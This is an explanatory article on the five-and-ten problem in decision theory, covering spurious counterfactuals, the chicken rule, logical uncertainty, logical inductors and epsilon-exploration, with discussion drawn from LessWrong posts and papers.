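So the claim is true of provability-logic agents only because of how they choose among the proofs. It is not true of all agents with a halting oracle. Benson-Tilsen's agent has one and still takes the $5 when its lists start in the wrong place. The oracle lets an agent give up on an outcome when no proof exists, whereas an ordinary program that started with the best outcome could search forever. If there are infinitely many outcomes and none is the highest, the agent has no best outcome to start with and needs ∞ or an explicit rule.

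cousin_it originally wrote that PA can't prove any spurious counterfactuals about this agent. Fallenstein pointed out an exception, which arises if the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10. PA can prove that taking the $10 brings $10 and that no outcome is higher, so it can prove that the agent will take the $10. "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $10" then becomes provable too. This spurious counterfactual is harmless, because the two actions now tie and the agent still takes the $10.

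In general, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it also proves that the action brings the best possible outcome. PA must then also prove that the action the agent does take brings an equally good outcome. Since the agent takes that action and PA proves only truths, the agent really gets that outcome. Another commenter concluded that only the harmful spurious counterfactuals need to be eliminated.

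### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen was not happy with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. With the explicit rule, PA can't prove which bill the agent will take, although anyone who assumes that PA is sound can prove it in a few lines. That proof uses a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The agent checks only for proofs in PA, so the proof doesn't trigger the rule, although one reader of Slepnev's post thought it must. Giving the agent the stronger theory would not let it foresee its choice, since the rule would then apply to proofs in that theory.

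Another reader asked what happens when the agent watches an exact copy of itself choose in the same situation. If the agent could use the copy's choice to prove its own, the rule would make it choose differently, and its reasoning would have been unsound. So an agent with the explicit rule can't prove its choice this way if its reasoning is sound, however strong the evidence. Fallenstein's exception shows, however, that an agent that searches from the best outcome down can sometimes prove its own choice.

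Benson-Tilsen also left open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The agent never acts on the rule, so it might delete the rule as unnecessary. But the rule determines what PA can prove about the agent, and without it the Löbian argument may work again.

The rule works poorly when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The obvious equivalent is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen considered this version in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, where an agent assigns probabilities to complete theories of the world, including theories about its own probabilities. In that framework, the rule may guarantee only that the action has an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

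Readers of Slepnev's post looked for milder fixes. One proposed that the agent ignore any action it can prove it will not take and choose the best of the rest. Nesov replied that the proof system would then determine the action, which he called fatalist decision-making. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent excludes the $10 from the comparison and takes the $5, regardless of the payoffs.

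Another reader wanted to define spurious counterfactuals directly, as those whose shortest proof relies on the "if" part being false. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such criterion by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Choosing correctly would then depend on details of the proof order that nobody knew how to describe in general.

### Proofs that go through something else

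*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the chicken rule can be bypassed. In its example, an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. The agent might be able to prove from brain scans that it will picture the 5, without first proving that it will take the $5. If it took the $10, it would have pictured the 10 as well as the 5, which is a contradiction, so it can prove any payoff for taking the $10. The post makes a similar argument about a perfect predictor whose prediction the agent can prove from the scans. The chicken rule does not help in either case, it argues, because the agent proves facts only about things that accompany its choice.

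This objection fails against Slepnev's agent. If PA proves that the agent will not picture the 10, and that taking the $10 requires picturing it, then with one more step of logic PA also proves that the agent will not take the $10. The rule applies whenever such a proof exists, even if the agent has not written it down, so the agent would take the $10 and the supposed facts about its brain would be false.

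The objection is more serious for an agent with limited time, which might find the spurious payoff before it draws the last inference. The designer can guard against this by running the check for "A ≠ 10" somewhat longer than the search for payoffs. Any spurious payoff the agent could find would then combine with the short genuine proof to give a proof of "A ≠ 10" that the check would already have found.

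The post also calls the rule a hack because it avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual. This objection is harder to answer. Nesov at first thought the rule did define counterfactuals. Since PA never refutes "A takes a", one can add that sentence to PA for each action and get a consistent theory of the action's consequences. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped, because one could do much the same by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But that requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, and he thought anyone who could do so had already solved the problem. A consistent theory of an untaken action also may not be a sensible one, and some decision problems exploit this.

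### Knowing everything provable is not enough

The chicken rule fixes the basic case without changing the proof system. It changes only what the agent does with the theorems it proves. The rule does affect what the agent can know, but only because the agent's proofs in PA are now about a different program.

Better beliefs alone do not help. Benson-Tilsen's agent can already find out whether any sentence has a proof in PA, so more computing time or better guesses about unproved theorems would add nothing to its knowledge of them. It still takes the $5 if 0 is at the top of its list for the $10, but takes the $10 if 10 is at the top of both lists.

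Benson-Tilsen nevertheless saw the result as a reason to study logical uncertainty. If agents that know all the consequences of their beliefs have to keep themselves ignorant to choose well, an agent that doesn't know them all might be able to reason coherently about a computation returning a different output from its actual one. Benson-Tilsen hoped this was possible but did not prove it. The corollary covers only agents that reason by proof, so it does not show that an agent that uses probabilities would escape the problem.

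## An agent that is uncertain of its own choice

An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs can run into a division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and knows the source code of its own program, A. The code determines what A returns, so the agent assigns probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to the other. If it will take the $5, its expected utility for taking the $10 is therefore 0/0.

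In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a LessWrong post by Demski (posting as abramdemski) and Garrabrant, Demski pointed out that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. So while an agent that relies on proofs can prove conflicting values for taking the $10, an agent that relies on probabilities has no defined value for taking it if it is certain it won't. Its designer must specify how it handles undefined values. If it skips actions that have them, it takes whichever bill it was already certain of taking.

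### The case for not knowing

The division by zero comes from omniscience, so the obvious remedy is to drop omniscience. A real program has not yet worked out its choice while it is still choosing. Suppose it gives each bill probability 0.5 and has read the text of U, so it is certain that U pays whatever A returns. Then P(U = 10 and A = 10) is 0.5, and

EU($10) = (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 10.

The expected utility of the $5 is 5, so the agent takes the $10. The 0.5 cancels out, so a probability of 0.001 would have given the same result. Once the agent knows that it will take the $10, it has already chosen and no longer needs the formula.

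This agent also avoids the spurious counterfactual that defeats the proof-searching agents. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it will take the $5. The material implication "A = 10 → U = 0" then has probability 0.999, because it is true whenever the agent takes the $5. But P(U = 0 | A = 10) is still 0, because the text of U rules out taking the $10 and getting nothing. Conditioning on A = 10 excludes the cases where the implication is vacuously true, and the result is well defined as long as P(A = 10) is above 0.

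Several people have hoped that logical uncertainty would help in this way. Benson-Tilsen wrote only that it "may offer a way" to reason about outputs a program does not return. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, were more cautious. They thought it plausible that a better understanding of logical uncertainty would shed some light on logical counterfactuals, but they were not sure that a satisfactory account of them exists. They called the simpler remedy of deliberately making the agent uncertain about its action unsatisfactory.

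*Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (swordsintoploughshares, 2018) makes the most enthusiastic case for an agent's uncertainty about its own choice. The post calls an agent autonomous with respect to itself if it cannot predict its own choice. It argues that this uncertainty has "a protective effect" and that the five-and-ten problem arises in agents that lack it. However, swordsintoploughshares described the argument as "mere intuition" and conceded that an agent with good logical probabilities could believe that it always takes the $5 and, consistently with that belief, always take it. A belief that it always takes the $10 would be just as consistent.

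One reader doubted that self-knowledge could be harmful in itself, and asked why an agent couldn't throw away this useless information as it does in other situations. That would be a different remedy from making the agent uncertain of its choice, because an agent that ignores what it knows about its choice while comparing its options has changed its decision rule rather than its beliefs.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

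The case for logical uncertainty assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions while it is choosing. Philosophers debated this assumption long before researchers studied programs that can read their own source code. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn proposed that an adequate model of a decision should not include probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

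One of their arguments is that betting odds can't measure a person's probability for their own act, as they do for other events on a common account of probability. If someone facing the two bills is offered a $1 ticket that pays $20 for taking the $5, they will buy it and take the $5, for a total of $24, however unlikely they previously thought this was. They buy the ticket because of the size of the prize, so the purchase isn't evidence of what they expected to do. Spohn and Levi also argued that such probabilities would be useless, since a person choosing between acts needs to know what each would bring, not how likely each is. The formula for conditional expected utility partly supports this, because the probability of the act cancels as it did above and matters only in that it can't be zero.

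Another of Levi's arguments resembles the five-and-ten problem. People who are certain they will choose rationally are also certain they will not take the worse option. As far as they can tell, that option is then no longer open to them, so the principle that they should choose the better one has nothing left to exclude.

James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that agents can have beliefs about their own acts because those beliefs are partly of their own making. Someone who decides to take the $10 becomes confident of taking it without needing evidence from past behaviour, because the decision makes the belief true. In the same year, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments from betting and uselessness and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in 2016 and argued that "deliberation welcomes prediction". The betting argument seems to prove less than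 Spohn and Levi wanted. It shows that offering a bet on an act is a poor way to measure an agent's belief about the act, but not that the agent has no such belief.

Using logical uncertainty to solve the problem requires Joyce to be right that an agent can reasonably assign probabilities to its own choices. But Joyce defends an agent that becomes confident of its choice because it has decided. His reply doesn't rule out an agent that takes the $5 because it has already become confident that it will. Spohn's view suggests a different design, in which the agent has no probabilities for its own output. This is hard to do when the agent is a program with access to its own source code, since it can reason about itself as it would about any other program. Its designer would have to identify every sentence that reveals its choice, including sentences about copies of it.

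Hájek has also argued that a conditional probability can exist even when the ratio formula gives 0/0. A point chosen at random on a globe has probability zero of lying exactly on the equator, but if it does lie there, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is clearly one half. He concludes that the ratio formula cannot be the definition of conditional probability. The symmetry of the globe determines the conditional probability in this example, but nothing comparable determines one given "A returns 10" when that sentence is mathematically false.

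### How much uncertainty is enough

In the favourable case, the agent was certain of how U works. If it has any doubt about U, the probability of its own action matters. Suppose U runs a long calculation, and the agent is 99% sure of "A = 10 → U = 10". This implication is false only if the agent takes the $10 and does not receive $10, so the probability of both happening is 0.01. Suppose also that the agent receives nothing in that case.

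| Probability of taking the $10 | Probability of receiving $10, given that it takes the $10 | Expected utility of the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is equally sure of the implication in every row. In the last row, however, all the probability it assigns to taking the $10 falls on cases in which U pays nothing, so it prefers the $5. A positive probability of taking the $10 makes the division possible, but if that probability is small, small errors about U still become large errors about the value of taking the $10.

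Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related suggestion, that an AI will always have some uncertainty because it can't fully know its hardware, even if it knows its source code perfectly. They answer that an agent can be 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem and "have the usual problem within that 95%".

Suppose an agent proves that, if the set-up is as described, taking the $5 brings 5 and taking the $10 brings 0. It weights this result by 0.95. In the remaining 5% of cases, it expects x from the $5 and y from the $10. The expected value of taking the $5 is then 4.75 + 0.05x, and the expected value of taking the $10 is 0.05y, so the agent takes the $5 unless y exceeds x by more than 95. If it takes the $5, the claim that taking the $10 brings 0 is vacuously true in the 95% of cases where the set-up is as described, and the argument from Löb's theorem can still work.

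### The agent hit by a cosmic ray

Demski and Garrabrant also object that a well-defined conditional probability can still be unreasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They write that something has gone wrong if this reasoning is why the agent always goes left.

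Suppose the left path holds $5 and the right path holds $10. A cosmic ray damages the agent with probability one in a million. A damaged agent picks a path at random, then loses $1,000 whichever path it picked. An undamaged agent always goes left.

This agent goes right only when it is damaged, so the expected utility of going right is 10 − 1,000 = −990. When it goes left, it is damaged about once in two million cases, so the expected utility of going left is about 5 − 0.0005 = 4.9995. It therefore goes left, as it expected to. If cosmic rays were a thousand times rarer, the expected utility of going right would still be −990, because the probability of a ray cancels out when conditioning on going right.

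The −990 is calculated correctly, since this agent does lose $1,000 whenever it goes right. But the loss comes from the damage, which would cost as much on the left path, and an undamaged agent that went right would have $10. Soares and Fallenstein made the same point with an earlier version of the example, in which an agent takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it took that action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. They concluded that conditional probabilities can contain spurious correlations that come from what could cause an agent to act and are irrelevant to the action's consequences.

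An agent that always went right when undamaged would be just as certain of its choice. It would expect −995 from the left path and almost 10 from the right, so it would go right. Each agent's habit produces the beliefs that support it, and the two agents are equally accurate about their own behaviour.

So far the agent is uncertain only about its hardware. The proposed remedy is logical uncertainty, in which the agent is unsure what its undamaged program will return. Let q be its probability that the undamaged program goes right. The probability of going right while damaged is 0.0000005, so

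EU(right) ≈ 10 − 1,000 × 0.0000005 / (q + 0.0000005).

If q is one half, this is about 9.999, and the agent goes right. It still goes right if q is one in ten thousand, where the value is about 5.02. If q is one in a hundred thousand, the value falls to −37.6, and the agent goes left.

This is the best evidence for the protective effect. A little doubt about its own deliberation helps the agent far more than doubt about its circuits, because doubt about deliberation adds cases in which the agent goes right for ordinary reasons. swordsintoploughshares drew a similar distinction between blind randomness and an agent's reflective uncertainty about itself. But the protection lasts only as long as the doubt, and q gets closer to zero as the agent works out more of its own program. An agent that begins with q at one in a hundred thousand goes left. Demski and Garrabrant argue that logical omniscience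 makes the problem unavoidable for an agent, but giving up omniscience does not remove it.

### Keeping some doubt on purpose

A designer might therefore prevent the agent from ever becoming certain of its choice. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas suggested that an "inconsequential grain of uncertainty" could solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent chooses a probability of taking the $10, strictly between 0 and 1, and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on that probability. Suppose it finds a proof of the spurious claim that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $10 with a tiny probability ε and expects 5 − 5ε. But its average payoff is actually 5 + 5ε, so the claim is false and Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove it.

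Garrabrant replied that this agent occasionally takes the $10, so it is more than uncertain. That makes the proposal a form of exploration, in which an agent tries actions at random to learn their results. He added that uncertainty alone would be worse because it would be unjustified. An agent that never takes the $10 but still assigns it probability ε has a false belief, which its designer installed to make a formula work.

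Gurkenglas then made ε smaller than every positive real number, so that the rare event never happens in practice and only prevents division by zero. Garrabrant objected that the random bit behind ε is supposed to leave the rest of the world unchanged, so the designer has in effect given the agent a ready-made counterfactual. To show how this could fail, he imagined two agents running the same program, each choosing a bill, and a checker that pays neither if they choose differently. Each agent ignores proofs about its own choice but still uses proofs about its twin's. By Löb's theorem it can prove that the twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless, so both agents take the $5.

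Gurkenglas answered that the twin has a random bit too, so neither agent can prove what the other will do. This works for exact twins but offers less protection against a predictor that has no such bit and works out the agent's likely choice. An agent would also need to recognise everything in its environment that depends on its choice.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent spreads its belief over possible "universes", each of which covers both its own behaviour and its surroundings. The agent that plans fully rates each action by what it expects to observe given that action, and this expectation is undefined if the agent gives the action probability zero. The paper therefore assumes a "grain of uncertainty",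 meaning that the agent gives every possible history and action a positive probability. It notes that this is easy to satisfy by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

That is enough to define the expected utilities, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to a universe in which it takes the $5 and receives $5. It gives the other 0.01 to a universe in which its choice is random and the payoff is equally likely to be 0, 1, 5 or 10. When it considers taking the $10, it has to discard the first universe, in which it never does that. Only the random universe is left, so the $10 has an expected utility of 4. The $5 has an expected utility of almost 5, so the agent takes it, and the first universe turns out to be the true one. A wider set of hypotheses would also include universes in which the agent takes the $10 and receives $10, but they would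 raise the estimate above 5 only if the agent gave them enough weight at the start.

More experience does not necessarily correct the error. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the true universe enough weight, but the result covers only histories that actually occur. They also review older results on agents that do not model themselves as part of the world. Such an agent may hold a "dogmatic belief" that any departure from its current policy would be catastrophic, and because it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. An agent can therefore be wrong about the actions it avoids even if it proves nothing about itself.

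### Why accuracy does not pick the right path

More accurate beliefs would not help the agent that goes left. It already knows how often cosmic rays strike, what each path holds and what it will do, and −990 is the correct average for the cases in which it goes right. An agent that began with q at one half would do better, but not because that belief was more accurate. Once the agents settle into their habits, an accurate q is close to 0 for the one that goes left and close to 1 for the one that goes right.

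A different decision rule works with the same beliefs. It keeps the probability of damage at one in a million whichever path the agent considers. The expected cost of damage is then $0.001 on both paths, so going right is worth $9.999 and going left $4.999. The agent goes right, even if it was certain that it would go left unless damaged. To use this rule, someone must decide to hold the probability of damage fixed but not the money the agent picks up. The agent's probabilities don't settle this, because they show that damage and going right occur together but not which causes the other.

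## An agent with good logical probabilities that still takes the $5

The probabilities in the cosmic-ray example were assumed. An agent could instead get them from an algorithm, introduced in 2016, that provably assigns good probabilities to logical sentences. In April 2017 Scott Garrabrant, one of the algorithm's developers, combined it with a simple decision rule and found that the resulting agent can take the $5 every time.

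### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language, such as that of PA, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 30 cents on day n, the sentence has probability 0.3 on that day, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

A theorem prover runs alongside the market and slowly publishes theorems. On day n, for instance, it might list every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

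A trader can profit from prices that violate the laws of probability without knowing which sentences are true. For example, if a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of "not φ" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents and collect $1 whether φ is true or false.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. The possible values of its holdings on a given day come from every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In the paper's example, "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day t, the trader has risked at most 50t cents, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

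The paper proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders, limits each to a budget, and adds up their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit, however the open sentences turn out. Such prices exist because every trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Without that requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and no price would stop it from trading. If the trader's orders change continuously, it has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

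### What the criterion guarantees

Many properties follow from this one criterion. The most relevant here are:

- The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.
- If an efficient program can write down one theorem for each day, the price of that day's theorem approaches $1, even if the prover needs vastly longer to reach it.
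- If no efficient method predicts a sequence of sentences, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. The price of "the nth digit of pi is 7" approaches 10 cents, if the digits really are hard to predict.
- If exactly one of several sentences is true each day, their prices on that day approach a total of $1.
- The prices of sentences about the inductor's own current prices become accurate.

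These are all long-run properties. According to another theorem in the paper, someone could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. So an agent that relies on the criterion alone cannot be sure of taking the right bill on any particular day. The fair test is whether it takes the right bill from some day onwards.

The paper says much less about probabilities conditional on false sentences. It defines the probability of φ given ψ as the usual ratio, using prices as probabilities, but sets it to 1 if the price of ψ is 0 or the ratio exceeds 1. It then proves that a logical inductor conditioned on ψ is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The agent could therefore condition on "A returns 10", which might seem to provide the missing guarantee of well-behaved prices for a world in which A does return 10.

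But if ψ contradicts the axioms, the theorem is trivially true. Once the prover has published enough to refute ψ, no assignment of truth values is compatible with both ψ and the published theorems. Without such an assignment, a trader's holdings can't be valued, so no trader counts as exploiting the prices, whatever they are.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They list seventeen properties people have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, and their algorithm has the first twelve. The sixteenth is giving reasonable answers to questions about contradictory states of affairs. In their example, a mathematician in 1993, asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, formal logic permits any answer, including 1 = 2.

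They expect an inductor to do reasonably well on such questions before the proof appears, because until then its prices have to allow for both answers. But they don't prove this, since the probability that the theorem is false still goes to 0 in the limit. They also connect this gap to decisions, citing Soares and Fallenstein's case for studying counterpossibles.

### Garrabrant's agent

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* poses the puzzle afresh each day, with a new agent that uses that day's prices. Write E_n for the expected payoff according to the prices on day n. The agent for day n is

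```
A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

U_n pays whatever A_n returns. A_n takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility and breaks ties in favor of the $10. The post divides the payoffs by ten, which keeps them between 0 and 1, the range for which the 2016 paper defines expectations.

Garrabrant would have liked to prove that A_n settles on 10, but he described a logical inductor with which it settles on 5. He built the inductor much as in the 2016 paper but gave one trader most of the money at the start. This trader bets to keep the expected payoff of the $5 at about 5 and that of the $10 at about 0, so the agent takes the $5.

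The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, so it doesn't lose money on them. Its bets about the $10 are badly wrong, but they apply only if the agent takes the $10, which it doesn't. The trader therefore starts the next day as rich as before and can place the same bets again.

### A bet that is void unless the agent takes the $10

The market sells only ordinary shares, so a trader has to build a conditional bet out of them, as the 2016 paper shows in its proof of the theorem about conditioning. To bet on φ conditional on ψ, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells q shares of ψ, where q is the current probability of φ given ψ. The bet costs nothing to enter because the sale brings in exactly the price of the share it buys. If ψ is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader owes nothing. If ψ is true, the trader holds a share of φ for which it has in effect paid q.

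A simplified market shows how the wrong price survives. Suppose the rich trader has $99 and stakes all of it on the claim that taking the $10 brings nothing. The other traders have $1 between them and stake it on the truth, that taking the $10 brings $10. A bet that pays $1 if U = 10, on condition that A = 10, then settles at a price of 1 cent. At that price the others can buy 100 bets, risking 1 cent on each, and the rich trader can sell them all 100, risking 99 cents on each.

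Let the share of "A = 10" cost 5 cents. The share of "A = 10 and U = 10" must then cost 0.05 cents for the ratio to be 1 in 100. The others buy 100 shares of "A = 10 and U = 10" for 5 cents and sell one share of "A = 10" for 5 cents. Three outcomes are possible while the prover has published neither the agent's choice nor its payoff:

| What happens | Value of the 100 shares they hold | What they owe on the share they sold | Their result | The rich trader's result |
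|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent takes the $10 and receives $10 | $100 | $1 | +$99 | −$99 |
| The agent takes the $10 and receives nothing | $0 | $1 | −$1 | +$1 |

At these prices the $10 has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $10, or 10 cents, so the agent takes the $5 and the first row applies. The rich trader loses no money despite being wrong about the $10, and the traders who were right gain nothing.

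In this simplified market, the price of the conditional bet equals the share of the money held by the traders who are right. If they hold 1% of the money, the expected payoff of taking the $10 is 10 cents. If they hold 49%, it is $4.90, which is still less than $5. The misleading trader therefore needs only slightly more than half of the money. With more than 90%, it could make the agent take $1 instead of the $10.

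The trick works only for the bill that the agent doesn't take. If the rich trader tried to set the expected payoff of the $5 at $8, the agent would take the $5, the bet would settle, and the trader would lose money every day. The trader would also lose all of its $99 if the agent took the $10 on even a single day.

In the 2016 construction, a trader may not place an order that could take it below its budget in any outcome that is still open. Until the prover has published the agent's choice, the rich trader must keep its $99 in reserve in case the second row applies, so it can't place the same bets on the next day's agent. Garrabrant therefore assumes that the prover works out A_n and U_n before day n + 1. If the prover is slower, the same trick works on a selection of days that are far enough apart.

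Conditional bets have the same weakness when people place them. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by market prices. Traders bet on how well things will go if the government adopts a certain policy, and the bets are void if it doesn't. Comments on two posts about futarchy, *Futarchy Fix* in 2017 and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025, link to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

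### How this fits with the guarantees

It may seem that the guarantees should rule this out. "A_n = 10 → U_n = 10" is a theorem for every n, and an efficient program can write these sentences down, so their prices on the relevant days approach $1. They do approach $1 here, but "A_n = 10" is false every day, so its price approaches 0 as well. The expected payoff of the $10 depends on the ratio of two prices that are both vanishing. In the simplified market, with prices that fit together, it might develop like this:

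| Price of "A = 10" | Price of "A = 10 and U = 10" | Price of "A = 10 → U = 10" | Expected payoff of the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.0005 | $0.9505 | $0.10 |
| $0.005 | $0.00005 | $0.99505 | $0.10 |
| $0.0005 | $0.000005 | $0.999505 | $0.10 |

Each of the three prices gets closer to the true value of its sentence, yet the expected payoff never improves. The guarantees limit how far a price can be from the truth, and an error of a twentieth of a cent is tiny by that measure. But the agent then divides by the price of "A = 10", which turns the error into one of almost $10.

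The price of "A = 10" also has to stay above zero for the example to work. If it were zero, the paper's convention would set every probability conditional on "A = 10" to 1, including that of the highest payoff. The agent would then expect the full $10 and take it. The convention has the same effect as Benson-Tilsen's search order that starts with the best outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted the convention because it simplified their proofs, and tell readers they may ignore it.

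Garrabrant's example refutes the claim that every logical inductor leads this agent to the $10, but some do. Suppose the rich trader instead held the expected payoff of the $10 at 10. The agent would take the $10, the trader's bets on it would settle, and the trader would break even because the bets were accurate. The resulting prices would also form a logical inductor, so the criterion alone doesn't determine which bill the agent takes. The example also doesn't show how often an inductor would go wrong if nobody had given a misleading trader most of the money.

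### Does the rich trader matter?

William_S, a commenter on the post, asked whether the rich trader was the basic difficulty or whether the agent could fail in other ways. Sam Eisenstat replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider something like a worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he called the question difficult. He based this partly on the "malignancy of the universal prior", the worry that some hypotheses in Solomonoff's method of prediction describe agents who predict accurately for a while in order to influence whoever relies on them.

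Assuming the worst case seems reasonable here, because bets on the untaken bill never settle and so the misleading trader never loses money on them. In an ordinary market, a trader who is badly wrong runs out of money, so the initial division of money matters little. Here that division, which is arbitrary, can permanently decide which bill the agent takes.

William_S also suggested a repair in which the market admits new traders whenever the agent faces a decision, with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some small number. The misleading trader would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat did not see how this could work. A conditional bet is void if its condition fails, so the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, not if the market merely expects that it might.

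He was right about the trader's wealth, but the repair might still help here. Suppose the new traders hold the price of "A = 10" at 5 cents while the price of "A = 10 → U = 10" rises to 99.9 cents. If the prices are consistent, "A = 10 and U = 10" then costs at least 4.9 cents, and taking the $10 has an expected payoff of at least $9.80. The agent takes the $10, but this good choice depends on the market keeping the price of "A = 5" up, although that sentence is false every day. Anyone who sold this share every day would make an unlimited profit from the new traders, so the prices would no longer form a logical inductor.

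### What a proof can repair

In reply to Garrabrant's post, cousin_it commented that agents with a halting oracle need no chicken rule. He concluded that Garrabrant's first problem seemed to be "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated". If so, the failure would come from the agent's limited knowledge of logic, which would strengthen the case for treating it as a problem of logical uncertainty.

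Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can handle the example as stated. He proposed an inductor that obeys propositional logic exactly every day, not just in the limit, and that gives probability 1 to every sentence the prover has already published. Once the prover has published the easy theorem "A = 10 → U = 10", the inductor must give "A = 10 and U = 10" exactly the same probability as "A = 10". The ratio of these probabilities is 1 however small they are, so the expected payoff of taking the $10 is $10. A probability of 0.999999 for the theorem wouldn't be enough, because the probability of "A = 10" could be smaller than the remaining error.

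According to Eisenstat, though, the aim was to handle problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from earlier cases. Garrabrant's puzzle doesn't require this, so Eisenstat called it "more of an illustration". Suppose U ran a calculation too long for the prover to finish before the agent had to choose. After many similar calculations, the inductor might be nearly certain of the result, but the result's price would stay slightly below $1, and the rich trader could again set the ratio arbitrarily. Eisenstat hoped for more of an analogy between agents with a provability oracle and agents that learn by induction, but he thought the inductive case was a different kind of problem and would need new ideas.

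His answer seems better than cousin_it's diagnosis, because Benson-Tilsen's agent can take the $5 even with an oracle. A logical inductor also approximates a coherent probability distribution rather than an oracle. If the agent always takes the $5, that distribution gives "A_n = 10" probability 0, so even in the limit the expected payoff of taking the $10 is undefined (0/0) on the usual definition.

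### Better probabilities or a better rule

The inductor's probabilities are good in the narrow sense. Its prices for "A_n = 5", "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 → U_n = 10" all approach the truth, often well before the prover confirms it, yet the agent still takes the $5. Eisenstat's stricter inductor is an improvement in the same sense and fixes the simplest version of the problem, but only when the prover has already established what taking the $10 would yield, which is when an agent least needs probabilities.

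A different decision rule can help without changing the algorithm that sets the prices. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* suggests epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose probability has fallen too low, so that bets on that action sometimes settle. The agent then takes the $10 on all but a small fraction of days, although the rule creates other difficulties. On the narrow reading, the case is evidence against treating the five-and-ten problem as a special case of logical uncertainty.

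On the broad reading, which also covers probabilities conditional on known falsehoods, the agent's beliefs are at fault, because an expected payoff of 0 for taking the $10 is an unreasonable answer to a question about a contradictory state of affairs. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasonable answers to such questions among the aims of reasoning under logical uncertainty, so the broad reading does more than make subsumption true by definition. But their criterion can't supply those answers, because it corrects a price only when a trader can profit from the error, and nobody can profit from a bet that never settles. A theory of logical uncertainty in the broad sense would need another standard for judging these probabilities.

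## An agent that learns by trying every action

Bets on the untaken bill never settle unless the agent sometimes takes that bill. Epsilon-exploration means taking each action with a small probability ε, in a way the agent cannot predict, so as to learn what the action brings. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds it to the inductor agent with two extra lines, where P_n is the probability given by the prices on day n:

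```
A_n():
    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε:   return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:  return 10
    otherwise: compare expected payoffs as before
```

As Demski and Garrabrant describe the rule, an agent that is too sure about its action takes a different one. The chicken rule has the same form, but a sound agent never acts on the chicken rule, whereas this agent does explore.

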